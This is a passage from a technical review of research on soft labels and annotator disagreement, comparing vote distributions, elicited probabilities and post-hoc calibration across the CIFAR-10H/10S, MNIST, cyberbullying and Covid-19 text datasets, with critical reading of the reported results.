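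Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the vote distributions, so that each image got the votes of another image. Accuracy fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. They conclude that the match between images and distributions is essential, but the test doesn't show that the ambiguity of individual images matters, because the shuffle also removes most of the correct labels. Nine times out of ten, a truck gets the votes for another kind of object. Shuffling distributions only within a category, such as among trucks, would have isolated the effect of ambiguity. Peterson and colleagues came closer to that test when they used category averages, and their classifier lost only part of its improvement.

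### Correcting a finished model

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* examines how much a researcher can gain without training on the votes. Its main dataset consists of 9,553 Instagram comments that a majority of five annotators considered cyberbullying. The task is to grade the comments as mild, moderate or severe. All five annotators gave the same grade to only 4.1% of them.

The researchers trained a DeBERTa model on majority labels and then corrected its output in several ways. The most flexible correction takes the model's three probabilities p and calculates new ones, q:

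$$q = \text{softmax}(W \log p + b)$$

The softmax function turns any three scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. W is a table of nine weights and b is a list of three offsets, so the map has 12 fitted numbers for the whole dataset. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero and each new score depends only on the same category's old probability, with one shared weight. The map can also make systematic changes, such as moving some probability from "mild" to "moderate" whenever the model gives "mild" a high probability.

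| Step | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Map, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Map, fitted to vote distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on vote distributions, then the same map | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated limit | 0.069 | 100% |

The limit is above zero because even a model that gave the whole population's exact split on a comment couldn't predict a sample of five votes exactly. The researchers estimated the limit by treating the recorded votes as the true split. This estimate is somewhat too low because a sample of five is, on average, more unanimous than its population. The usual correction multiplies the estimate by 5/4, which gives 0.086. With that limit, temperature scaling would have achieved 54% of the possible improvement and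 the full procedure about three quarters.

Retraining on the votes improved the score by only 0.007 when both models used the map. The gain is probably real, since the model trained on votes scored better in all five repetitions with different random starts. There was no gain on the 487 severe comments, which matter most to a moderator.

Even cruder corrections did nearly as well. One used only the model's top category and always predicted the average vote distribution for that category. It scored 0.154, about the same as the model trained on votes, which scored 0.155 before any correction. The researchers also applied the map to Qwen3.6-27B, a general language model that had not been trained on any of these comments, and its score improved from 0.342 to 0.149.

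One annotator's grade per comment is enough to fit the map. In a separate comparison, this gave the same score as using all five grades (0.146), because the map's 12 numbers are fitted to thousands of comments at once. The grades do have to be individual ones. A map fitted to majority labels did worse because those labels leave out the minority's answers.

The researchers repeated the steps on two other datasets. In EPIC, annotators judge whether a text is ironic, and in ConvAbuse, they grade abuse in conversations with chatbots on five levels. The table gives the share of the possible improvement achieved after each step.

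| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to votes | Training on votes, then the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram severity | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

The map added nothing over temperature scaling on EPIC and did slightly worse on ConvAbuse, perhaps because a map for five categories has 30 numbers to fit. Training on votes helped a little on all three datasets. The researchers conclude that calibration recovers most of what a model can recover, but this holds for ConvAbuse only because no method did well there. Temperature scaling achieved 27% of the possible improvement on that dataset, and the best method achieved 32%.

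### Which items people disagree about

The language-inference results seem to favour collecting votes, while the cyberbullying results seem to favour correcting the model afterwards. Much of this conflict disappears when we consider separately how well a model matches human votes on average and how well it tells ambiguous items from clear ones. Temperature scaling and the map apply the same correction to every item, so two comments with the same output before the correction will still have the same output after it, even if people agree about one and disagree about the other. Such a correction can remove overconfidence across the dataset, but it can't add information about a particular item.

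Kohli's results allow a rough estimate of the two effects. Vote distributions lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.079. Splitting the score into calibration and resolution, as Murphy did for human forecasters, shows that about 0.028 of the improvement came from better calibration and 0.011 from better resolution. Smoothing by 30% achieved 0.021 of the calibration gain but only 0.001 of the resolution gain. Resolution also depends on whether a model chooses the right category, so it isn't a pure measure of recognising ambiguity, but the entropy correlation results show the same pattern.

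If this explanation is right, training on votes should improve entropy correlation wherever it was measured, and smoothing should not. The table shows the results. The type of correlation differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset and model | Votes per item | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Vote distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 100 | 0.487 | 0.446 to 0.489 | 0.643 |
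| ChaosNLI, small classifier | 100 | 0.130 | not tested | 0.284 |
| CIFAR-10H | about 51 | 0.290 | 0.212 | 0.391 |
| CIFAR-10H, ambiguous images | about 50 | 0.353 | not tested | 0.493 |
| Instagram severity | 5 | 0.116 | not reported | 0.117 |

The first four rows fit. On CIFAR-10H, smoothing even gave a worse correlation than majority labels did. The Instagram comments don't fit, because training on their votes didn't change the correlation. Applying the map afterwards raised it to 0.143, so a correction that treats all comments alike improved the ranking more than the votes on individual comments did.

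Noise explains part of this, because five votes give an unreliable measure of disagreement, which lowers every correlation with that measure. In Kohli's experiment, training on five votes per pair raised the correlation by 0.106, measured against all 100 votes. With only five votes as the test, the increase would still have been perhaps 0.06. Singh and colleagues also found a correlation 24% stronger than with hard labels on the politeness data, which have only 6.7 votes per item.

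The comments themselves probably account for the rest. About three quarters of them were contested, so a model had few clear comments to distinguish from the contested ones. Whether an insult counts as mild or moderate may also depend more on the annotator than on the wording, in which case the text contains little to help a model predict disagreement. Teaching a model which items are ambiguous therefore requires votes on individual items, but those votes only help if the ambiguity is visible in the input.

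The quality of the model also matters. On ChaosNLI, DeBERTa trained on hard labels had a higher correlation (0.487) than Singh and colleagues' small classifier trained on vote distributions (0.284). This DeBERTa had already been trained on natural language inference. Without that earlier training, it reached a similar correlation (0.497) only when trained on vote distributions. For a project with a weak model, switching to a better one may improve the ranking as much as collecting a hundred votes per item.

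In one simulation, knowing where people disagree also did little to help catch a model's mistakes when the model's own confidence was available. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* simulated a system that sends 30% of comments to human moderators and grades the rest itself. When it sent the comments the model was least confident about, it graded 77.0% of the rest correctly, judged by the majority label. Choosing comments by the annotators' actual disagreement gave 75.0%, and combining the two gave 77.2%. A moderator might still want to know that a comment divides people.

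## CIFAR-10S: training on distributions elicited from individuals

A project with only a few annotators can't collect 51 votes per image, but it can ask each annotator for probabilities. In the most direct test of this approach, Collins and colleagues trained the same classifiers on CIFAR-10H votes and on CIFAR-10S, which they built from the probabilities that about six people stated for each image.

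### The annotators and the images

The researchers recruited 248 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All spoke English as their first language. Each labelled 25 different images and two repeats, which gave 6,200 labels for 1,000 images, not counting the repeats.

The researchers chose 886 of the images because their CIFAR-10H votes had an entropy of at least 0.25. They chose the other 114, which had an entropy of at most 0.1, so that nearly every batch would include three clear pictures. The 0.25 threshold admits even mildly ambiguous pictures, since an image on which 47 of 51 people chose one category and four chose another has an entropy of 0.27.

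The annotators seem to have been about equally skilled. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024), in *dopanim*, calculated that the annotators matched the official label 84.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points between people. Because each person labelled only 25 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 7 points. Weighting annotators by reliability would therefore probably have been little better than the simple average that Collins and colleagues used.

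### How closely the labels matched the votes

Across images, the entropy of the T2 clamped labels had a correlation of 0.596 with the entropy of the CIFAR-10H votes. Collins and colleagues call the two sets of labels remarkably similar, but they did not calculate the correlation that six ordinary votes would have given. Kohli's sentence pairs allow a rough comparison. Entropy from three votes had a correlation of 0.44 with entropy from all 100, and entropy from ten votes had a correlation of 0.74. A correlation of 0.596 is therefore about what one would expect from six votes, although the two datasets are very different. Stated probabilities can also include an annotator's own doubt, which a vote leaves out, so a lower correlation isn't necessarily a fault.

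The mean Wasserstein distance between the two sets of labels was 0.028, which is hard to interpret because Collins and colleagues don't say how far apart they placed the categories. If all categories were 1 apart, only 2.8% of the probability would have to move, on average, to turn one label into the other. That is implausibly little, since with 51 votes, sampling error alone shifts the shares of an image with an 80/20 split by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The researchers probably used a different spacing or calculation, so this distance shouldn't be compared with those Chung and colleagues reported for faces.

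Only about 7% of people changed the category they rated most probable on the repeated images, so the answers were fairly stable. This doesn't rule out misunderstanding, because someone who misunderstands a form can give the same wrong answer twice.

Every participant read the same third-person instruction, so the study can't show how the instruction affected the labels. It may have made them more like votes, which would improve their scores in any test that uses votes as the reference.

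### The training experiment

The researchers used 7,000 CIFAR-10H images for training and 3,000 for testing. Only 900 of the training images had CIFAR-10S labels, so only those labels differed between conditions. The other 6,100 kept their official hard labels. A second test used 100 held-out images with CIFAR-10S labels.

The researchers trained three standard image networks, ResNet-34A, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, from scratch with five random starts each, for 15 runs per type of label. They measured cross-entropy against the human labels, a calibration error similar to ECE, and the loss after an attack that alters pixels slightly to mislead the model. Lower values are better on all three measures. The results tables do not include accuracy.

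The first comparison averaged all the available answers for each image. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy, vote test | Calibration error, vote test | Loss after attack, vote test | Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10S test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 2.026 ± 0.18 | 0.277 ± 0.01 | 15.455 ± 7.5 | 4.460 ± 0.49 |
| Random labels | 1.770 ± 0.16 | 0.226 ± 0.02 | 13.476 ± 1.39 | 3.093 ± 0.53 |
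| Uniform labels | 1.599 ± 0.13 | 0.203 ± 0.02 | 10.199 ± 3.82 | 2.923 ± 0.26 |
| 51 votes, averaged | 1.325 ± 0.07 | 0.201 ± 0.01 | 8.750 ± 1.80 | 2.558 ± 0.16 |
| Six elicited labels, averaged | 1.369 ± 0.07 | 0.203 ± 0.01 | 8.872 ± 1.63 | 2.591 ± 0.19 |

Votes did slightly better than elicited labels on every measure, but the differences are well within the intervals. As Collins and colleagues conclude, elicited labels gave comparable results with about 8.5 times fewer annotators, though this doesn't prove that the two kinds of label are equally good. If the runs were independent, the cross-entropy figures are compatible with anything from a 0.06 advantage for elicited labels to a 0.14 advantage for votes.

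The paper pays too little attention to the uniform labels. They presumably put 10% on every category, so they contain no information about the picture. Yet replacing 900 hard labels with them achieved 65% of the elicited labels' improvement in cross-entropy on the vote test, and all of the improvement in calibration. Most of the gain over hard labels therefore came from making the models less confident. Human answers did improve cross-entropy further on that test, where the intervals for uniform and elicited labels don't overlap.

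These models were very overconfident, which left a lot of room for improvement. A model that always assigns 10% to each of the ten categories has a cross-entropy of 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10), whatever the labels are. Every model in the study scored worse than that on the 100 CIFAR-10S test images. Their predictions were surely more accurate than uniform guessing, but cross-entropy heavily penalized their confident errors.

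A different training procedure would have removed much of this problem. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a ResNet-18 on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images for 200 epochs, with random crops and flips. With majority labels alone, it reached a cross-entropy of 0.728 on held-out votes, compared with 2.026 for the hard-label models in the CIFAR-10S study. The two studies used different networks and test images, but this gap of 1.3 is nearly twice the 0.7 difference between hard labels and 51 votes on the CIFAR-10S study's vote test. The CIFAR-10S results may therefore overstate how much soft labels would improve a well-trained classifier.

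### One person's label at a time

Collins and colleagues then switched to de-aggregated training, drawing one annotator's label for each image in each batch.

| Test labels | Training labels | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 51 votes | 1.293 ± 0.08 | 0.194 ± 0.01 | 8.577 ± 1.91 |
| Votes | Six elicited labels | 1.281 ± 0.06 | 0.184 ± 0.01 | 8.406 ± 1.75 |
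| CIFAR-10S | 51 votes | 2.459 ± 0.21 | 0.311 ± 0.02 | 8.334 ± 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10S | Six elicited labels | 2.355 ± 0.14 | 0.297 ± 0.03 | 8.405 ± 1.59 |

The elicited labels now did better on five of the six measures. The researchers describe the benefits as substantial, but all six pairs of intervals overlap. On the vote test, the difference in cross-entropy is 0.012, which is smaller than the width of either interval.

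The intervals may exaggerate the uncertainty because they combine three networks, so part of their width comes from differences between architectures that affect both types of label. Comparing the two labels within each architecture could reveal smaller effects. The intervals may understate the uncertainty in another way, because they reflect variation between runs but not the choice of test images. The CIFAR-10S test has only 100 images, and a different 100 could change the results noticeably.

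De-aggregation lowered the cross-entropy on the vote test by 0.088 for elicited labels and by 0.032 for votes. The expected loss is the same with or without de-aggregation, so any real improvement has to come from how training proceeds. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a similar pattern in simulated vote samples, where single labels helped when there were few votes but made no clear difference with the full distribution.

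They also measured the curvature of the loss around the trained model. The largest curvature was 105 after training on sampled labels and 242 after training on full distributions. Cycling through the votes in a fixed order gave 104, so the flatter result doesn't depend on drawing the labels at random. The flatter models scored no better when the full votes were available, although many researchers associate flatter solutions with better generalisation. Flatness explains at most part of the gain in CIFAR-10S, which is itself uncertain because its intervals overlap too.

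### With one or two annotators

The difference between the formats was much clearer when the researchers limited the number of annotators per image.

| Test labels | Annotators | Training labels | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 2 | Votes | 1.71 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 14.16 ± 0.67 |
| Votes | 2 | Elicited | 1.49 ± 0.08 | 0.22 ± 0.01 | 11.57 ± 0.44 |
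| Votes | 1 | Votes | 2.17 ± 0.11 | 0.29 ± 0.01 | 19.20 ± 0.86 |
| Votes | 1 | Elicited | 1.58 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 12.57 ± 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10S | 2 | Votes | 3.37 ± 0.42 | 0.34 ± 0.08 | 13.13 ± 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10S | 2 | Elicited | 2.88 ± 0.17 | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 11.39 ± 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10S | 1 | Votes | 4.49 ± 0.31 | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 17.85 ± 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10S | 1 | Elicited | 2.90 ± 0.31 | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 12.13 ± 1.31 |

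With one annotator, the elicited label did better on every measure, and only the calibration intervals on the CIFAR-10S test overlap. With two annotators, it did better on five of six measures. The gap in loss after the attack is clear on both tests, but the cross-entropy intervals overlap slightly.

One vote is a hard label, so training on it was bound to produce overconfident models. A fairer baseline for one elicited label is a label that takes equally little effort to collect and also lowers confidence, such as the uniform labels from the first comparison. Models trained on uniform labels scored 1.599 on the vote test and 2.923 on the CIFAR-10S test, almost the same as the 1.58 and 2.90 for models trained on one annotator's stated probabilities. The uniform-label models had lower calibration error on both tests (0.203 and 0.311).

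This comparison draws on two separate sets of runs, and without accuracy figures we can't tell whether uniform labels made the models worse at choosing the right category. They probably did some harm, since a uniform label doesn't identify the correct category. Still, we can't attribute the advantage of one person's probabilities over one person's click to the content of those probabilities until someone compares them with a smoothed click on the same 900 images. Two annotators' elicited labels had a lower cross-entropy than uniform labels on both tests, but the intervals again overlapped.

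### Which parts of the form mattered

The researchers compared T2 clamped labels with the three constructions that leave out part of each answer. The last row simulates a form without numbers, in which people only pick their top two categories and the two get equal weight. All the models used de-aggregated labels from six annotators.

| Labels | Assumed seconds per image | Cross-entropy, votes | Calibration error, votes | Loss after attack, votes | Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10S | Calibration error, CIFAR-10S |
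|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 uniform | 76.8 | 1.320 ± 0.08 | 0.187 ± 0.01 | 8.647 ± 1.72 | 2.512 ± 0.12 | 0.317 ± 0.04 |
| T1 clamped | 115.2 | 1.299 ± 0.06 | 0.190 ± 0.01 | 8.385 ± 1.55 | 2.501 ± 0.18 | 0.306 ± 0.03 |
| T2 uniform | 153.6 | 1.287 ± 0.10 | 0.180 ± 0.02 | 8.345 ± 1.63 | 2.437 ± 0.16 | 0.293 ± 0.04 |
| T2 clamped | 192.0 | 1.281 ± 0.06 | 0.184 ± 0.01 | 8.406 ± 1.75 | 2.355 ± 0.14 | 0.297 ± 0.03 |
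| Top two, equal weight | 76.8 | 1.300 ± 0.06 | 0.180 ± 0.01 | 8.639 ± 1.46 | 2.448 ± 0.15 | 0.313 ± 0.02 |

Within each column, all the intervals overlap one another. The intervals also all overlap for the loss after an attack on the CIFAR-10S test, which ranged from 8.405 to 9.029 with intervals of at least ±1.25.

Switching from T1 to T2 lowered the cross-entropy under both redistribution rules and on both tests, as did switching from uniform to clamped labels. This consistency is mildly encouraging, but the comparisons aren't independent because they share training images and annotators. T2 clamped labels had their largest advantage on the CIFAR-10S test, whose reference labels are also T2 clamped. A model trained on such labels learns where the clamping rule puts leftover probability mass, so it should do better on that test even if the rule is arbitrary.

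The comparison between equal weights and stated probabilities is the most useful for a project choosing a form. Stated probabilities with clamping gave a cross-entropy of 1.281 on the vote test, against 1.300 for equal weights, but equal weights had the lower calibration error (0.180 against 0.184). Collins and colleagues conclude that relative probabilities make labels more effective, but the cross-entropy difference of 0.019 is weak support for that because each result is uncertain by 0.06. If the intervals treat the 15 runs as independent, establishing a difference that small would take roughly 300 runs of each kind, or fewer if runs were compared within each architecture.

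The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether asking for numbers is worth the effort. Only 13% of the training labels differed between conditions, which limits how much the method of constructing labels could affect the results. The equal-weight labels also came from people who had filled in the whole form. On a form with only two buttons, people might choose a second category more casually, and a 50/50 label would then exaggerate their doubt. Still, these results fit the experiment on faces, in which ticks predicted votes better than tokens did.

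### Label smoothing

In an appendix, Collins and colleagues compare the human labels with label smoothing, which needs no human annotation. They spread 5% of the probability from each hard label across all ten categories, an amount they chose after trying nine on validation data.

| Test labels | Training labels | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Label smoothing | 1.368 ± 0.19 | 0.175 ± 0.05 | 6.965 ± 1.70 |
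| Votes | 51 votes | 1.293 ± 0.08 | 0.194 ± 0.01 | 8.577 ± 1.91 |
| Votes | Six elicited labels | 1.281 ± 0.06 | 0.184 ± 0.01 | 8.406 ± 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10S | Label smoothing | 2.674 ± 0.33 | 0.299 ± 0.05 | 9.375 ± 3.40 |
| CIFAR-10S | 51 votes | 2.459 ± 0.21 | 0.311 ± 0.02 | 8.334 ± 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10S | Six elicited labels | 2.355 ± 0.14 | 0.297 ± 0.03 | 8.405 ± 1.59 |

On the vote test, smoothing had the best calibration and robustness, and human labels had the best cross-entropy. On the CIFAR-10S test, elicited labels did better than smoothing on all three measures, though by only 0.002 for calibration. All the intervals overlap here too.

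The researchers argue that smoothing misses meaningful doubt because it gives an image of a deer the same probability of being a ship as of being a dog. This could explain its worse cross-entropy on the harder images. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the researchers appear to have smoothed all 7,000 training labels, whereas the human soft labels covered only 900. They did not report combining human labels for the 900 ambiguous images with smoothed labels for the other 6,100, which a project with a limited budget could easily do. They also did not report temperature scaling, which would have corrected some of the overconfidence after training.

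### What the labels cost

At a median of 32 seconds per form, six annotators need 6 × 32 = 192 seconds per image. CIFAR-10H annotators took about 1.8 seconds per click on the same images, so 51 votes need 51 × 1.8 = 92 seconds. CIFAR-10S therefore used far fewer people per image but about twice as much labelling time, enough to collect about 107 CIFAR-10H votes.

Eliciting fewer labels would take less time but also reduce quality. Two elicited labels took 64 seconds and gave a cross-entropy of 1.49 on the vote test, compared with 1.293 for all 51 votes, which took 92 seconds. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have no clear advantage when annotation time is taken into account.

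The gap is smaller if we count the whole session. The figure of 1.8 seconds per vote excludes the practice rounds and attention checks that Battleday and colleagues used for CIFAR-10H. Their participants spent about 15 minutes producing 200 usable votes, which is 4.5 seconds per vote, or 230 seconds for 51 votes. Each participant earned $1.50, so 51 votes cost about 38 cents per image. Six elicited labels cost about 43 cents at $8 an hour, not counting instructions and repeated images. A project could make votes cheaper again by keeping the same annotators, which would spread the cost of practice over more images.

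The times for the shorter forms are assumptions. The researchers recorded only the total of 32 seconds and divided it equally among five inputs, which gives 6.4 seconds each. But choosing a category takes one click, while excluding categories can take eight, and typing a number requires deciding on it first. If picking two categories took twice as long as a CIFAR-10H click, six people would need about 22 seconds per image instead of the assumed 77. Equal-weight labels would then take much less annotator time than 51 votes and be nearly as good by the figures above. Checking this would require building the two-click form and timing people as they use it.

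Using fewer annotators can matter more than saving time when few people can do the work. Collins and colleagues mention medicine, criminal justice, and object-recognition tools that adapt to one visually impaired user, who may be the only available annotator. But 32 seconds of a specialist's time is expensive, and the study doesn't show how well specialists would fill in the form, because its participants were crowd workers naming everyday objects.

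### Later work with CIFAR-10S

Sucholutsky, Collins, Bhatt, Weller and colleagues compared CIFAR-10S with several other label sets for the same 10,000 images. For one new set, CIFAR-10DS, annotators used ten sliders to rate how well each category matched the image. Because CIFAR-10S covers only 1,000 images, the researchers filled in the other 9,000 with either hard labels or the two highest slider ratings.

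They also trained networks on small samples. The table gives the cross-entropy with 80 and with 8 training images per category.

| Training labels | 80 per category | 8 per category |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10S, the rest hard labels | 1.68 | 2.15 |
| CIFAR-10S, the rest from sliders | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| All ten sliders | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Label smoothing, about 5% | 1.73 | 2.19 |
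| Label smoothing, about 20% | 1.71 | 2.13 |

CIFAR-10S again did about as well as the votes, but so did heavy label smoothing. With 80 images per category, smoothing by 20% achieved about 70% of the votes' improvement over hard labels, and with 8 images it scored slightly better than the votes. The researchers kept only the best random start for each network and reported no intervals, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 mean little. With 8 images per category, all the models scored close to 2.303, the loss from always giving the ten categories equal probability.

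Their slider data also help show whether annotators should give numbers for more than two categories, a question the original form left open. The researchers kept the top two, three, four or all ten slider ratings for the images without CIFAR-10S labels and trained networks on each version.

| Categories with a rating | Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 photographs | Cross-entropy, ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|
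| 2 | 0.46 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.60 |

Two categories were enough for pictures like those in the training set, while four worked better for the most unfamiliar ones. Using all ten ratings gave the worst result on both. These results fit the decision to ask for at most two probabilities, but annotators used the sliders to rate how well each category matched, not how probable it was. If several people leave the "frog" slider slightly above zero for a picture of a truck, rescaling turns those small ratings into probability that nobody meant to give. Asking for probabilities for all ten categories might work better.

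Herde and colleagues also used sliders, for 15 kinds of easily confused animals, but told annotators to set them by relative likelihood and to leave a slider at zero only if they were certain the animal was not of that kind. This form avoids both the arithmetic and the separate "definitely not" boxes, but the researchers did not compare it with the CIFAR-10S form on the same images.

Collins and colleagues used the official CIFAR-10 labels as their hard labels, but individual annotators put another category first about 16% of the time. The average of six answers must therefore sometimes favour a different category from the official one, so the gain over hard labels combines the effect of using soft labels with the effect of changing the top category. Pavlovic and colleagues controlled for this by comparing training on CIFAR-10S distributions with training on the top category of each distribution,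 so that both sets of labels had the same top category.

They used four kinds of network, including a small vision transformer, and trained each from six random starts. Models trained on the distributions varied less in confidence between starts. They were also confident about images that annotators found clear and unsure about those they found ambiguous. This pattern was much weaker with the hard version of the labels. The researchers show these results only as plots of behaviour late in training and give no accuracy or calibration figures for CIFAR-10S. Their control suggests that the stated doubt affects what a network learns, but it does not measure how much this helps on new images.

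## Elicited soft labels for digits, text and medicine

Pavlovic and colleagues ran their main experiment on images of digits and report accuracy and the match with human answers, as well as plots. Their annotators did not type probabilities, so the experiment also tests whether a simpler form can produce useful soft labels. Studies of tweets and patient records extend the question beyond images.

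### Yes, no or unsure for ten digits

The researchers chose 3,045 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 2,484 from Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of synthetic digits that a neural network made by blending two digits. The original labels in Ambiguous-MNIST are probability distributions from an MNIST classifier. The researchers used a small network's training record to include easy, hard and ambiguous images, so difficult digits are much more common in the sample than in MNIST as a whole.

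For each image, the 480 annotators, from France, Germany and the United States, answered yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9. Each annotator labelled about 70 images, and each image got about six sets of answers (between three and ten). The median session lasted 14.6 minutes, or roughly 12 seconds per image if it covered all 70. That is well under half the time CIFAR-10S annotators took per image, although a digit is probably easier to judge than a blurred photograph.

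| Measure | MNIST | Synthetic digits |
|---|---|---|
| Images with unanimous answers | 60% | 19% |
| Images whose majority label differed from the original | about 3% | about 33% |
| Average share of annotators unsure about at least one digit | 14% | 42% |

When an MNIST label changes, the original may still be correct. If someone was asked to write a 7, then 7 is the right label even if most readers see a 1. The synthetic digits had no writer, so a changed label there means that the annotators' label differed from the classifier's.

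### Better labels and softer labels

The researchers trained three small networks from six random starts each. Two were plain networks with one and two hidden layers, and the third was LeNet, an early convolutional network. They trained each network separately on the original labels, on hard labels for the new majority category, and on the annotators' soft labels. Comparing results from the original and majority labels shows the effect of relabelling, while comparing the majority and soft labels shows the effect of softness, because the top category stays the same.

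The table gives the change in accuracy at each step, in percentage points, for the three networks in the order above. Accuracy is measured against the annotators' majority label, separately for images with unanimous answers and those with disputed ones. An "unsure" answer counts as 0.5 in the soft labels.

| Test images | Relabelling | Softness |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | +0.6, −0.9, −0.4 | +1.2, +1.9, +1.6 |
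| MNIST, disputed | +1.7, −0.4, −0.2 | +0.9, +4.9, +2.9 |
| Synthetic, unanimous | +14.0, +9.0, +14.8 | +6.0, +7.1, +4.0 |
| Synthetic, disputed | +1.3, +0.7, +4.4 | +4.6, +6.3, +4.4 |

The control matters most for the unanimous synthetic digits. Without it, soft labels would have appeared to add 16 to 20 points, but more than half of that gain came from correcting the top category. Softness itself added 4.0 to 7.1 points on the synthetic digits. The gains on MNIST were smaller, and were statistically significant only for the two larger networks on disputed images.

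The effects of softness and of a correct top category are harder to separate for the synthetic digits than for MNIST. The synthetic digits' original labels were already distributions, so relabelling changed both their source, from machine to human, and their form, from soft to hard. If softness helps in general, the relabelling column understates the value of a correct top category. The test sets are also small. Only about a fifth of the 373 synthetic test images were unanimous, so a single image changes the score on that subset by more than a percentage point.

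Testing against the original MNIST labels is a useful check because those labels don't depend on the annotators. On disputed images, LeNet scored 72.5% after training on the original labels, 69.8% on majority labels, and 73.7% or 74.7% on soft labels, depending on the weight for "unsure". The network with two hidden layers gained similarly from soft labels, but the simplest network didn't gain consistently. Soft labels therefore seem to help the larger networks even when the test labels come from a different source, although LeNet scored only one or two points higher with them than with the original labels.

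### The match with people's answers

Softness had a larger effect on KL divergence from the human labels. These are LeNet's results.

| Training labels | MNIST, unanimous | MNIST, disputed | Synthetic, unanimous | Synthetic, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 2.214 | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| New majority | 0.175 | 1.661 | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| Soft, "unsure" = 0.5 | 0.181 | 0.669 | 0.262 | 0.479 |
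| Soft, "unsure" = 1 | 0.183 | 0.660 | 0.265 | 0.468 |

Compared with majority labels, soft labels cut LeNet's divergence on disputed images by 60% for MNIST and 47% for the synthetic digits. Divergence for the other two networks fell by 33% to 41%. On unanimous images, LeNet's divergence hardly changed, so the soft labels did not make it underconfident on clear digits.

Pavlovic and colleagues did not compare their soft labels with label smoothing or temperature scaling. Their control rules out a better top category as the explanation, but not lower confidence. On Kohli's sentence pairs, smoothing improved KL divergence by more than half as much as the votes did, and it might do the same here. The category "not a digit" may also have contributed. None of the original labels is "not a digit", so a network trained on them learns to give that category almost no probability and is then penalized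 heavily whenever an annotator rejected all ten digits.

The networks' confidence is better evidence that they learned something about individual images. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between a network's confidence in an image and the share of annotators who were unsure about it. For the network with two hidden layers, the correlation on MNIST was −0.71 after training on soft labels and −0.36 after training on majority labels. On the synthetic digits it was −0.72 and −0.38, and only −0.10 after training on the classifier's original distributions. Uniform smoothing would be unlikely to double the correlation. However, the figures are from the last five epochs of training, so they may reflect how well a network had fitted its own labels more than how it would handle new images.

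The weight given to "unsure" made almost no difference. The test labels used a weight of 0.5, which should favour networks trained with the same weight, yet LeNet did marginally better on disputed images with a weight of 1. The entropies of the two versions of the labels had a rank correlation above 0.99. This is partly because the weight matters only when somebody answers "yes" to one digit and "unsure" to another. Otherwise, dividing by the total cancels it. Averaging over six people shrinks the difference further.

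Pavlovic and colleagues warn against extending their results to natural photographs, medical images or language. They used small networks so that memorisation would not hide the effect of the labels, and larger networks may behave differently. The KL results also support a narrower conclusion than the accuracy results. The test distributions came from the same form, annotators and scoring rule as the training labels, so a network can do well partly by learning how people use the word "unsure".

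### Blended images and image attributes

After training on the synthetic digits with their original labels, LeNet matched those labels on 88% of disputed images but matched the annotators' majority on 56%. Soft labels can therefore be easy for a network to learn without describing what people see.

*Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), a follow-up study by Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, asked people what they saw in the blended images of mixup and found a similar mismatch between their answers and the labels that mixup assigns. For example, if a picture is 70% truck and 30% frog by pixel values, mixup labels it 70/30, but people may see only a truck. Early results suggest that training on people's answers could improve models, particularly when the labels also account for how unsure people were. Nobody can label every possible blend, so the researchers suggest training a model to predict the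 proportions that a person would report.

The problem of leftover probability mass doesn't arise in CUB-S, the bird dataset by Collins, Barker and colleagues. A bird can have both a red wing and a hooked beak, so the probabilities of its attributes don't have to add up to 100%.

### Confidence and second choices on text

Wu and colleagues tested their confidence ratings on two collections of text about Covid-19, and their second labels on only the first. The first contains 3,221 tweets sorted into four attitudes to the vaccine, with one to three annotators per tweet. The second contains 1,480 articles that debunk false claims, sorted into ten topics, with one to six annotators per article.

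The researchers fine-tuned a version of BERT that had already been trained on Covid-related tweets. They tested it on items whose annotators had agreed with high confidence, plus some articles with a single very confident annotator. Such a test set contains little disagreement, so the usual objection to majority-label ECE is weaker here. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is averaged over the categories.

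| Training labels | Tweets, F1 | Tweets, ECE | Articles, F1 | Articles, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2 | 0.237 | 67.1 | 0.211 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
| The same vote with label smoothing | 68.8 | 0.167 | 68.8 | 0.096 |
| Soft label from first choice and confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| Soft label with second choice added | 74.5 | 0.106 | not available | not available |
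| Soft label corrected for annotators' records | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

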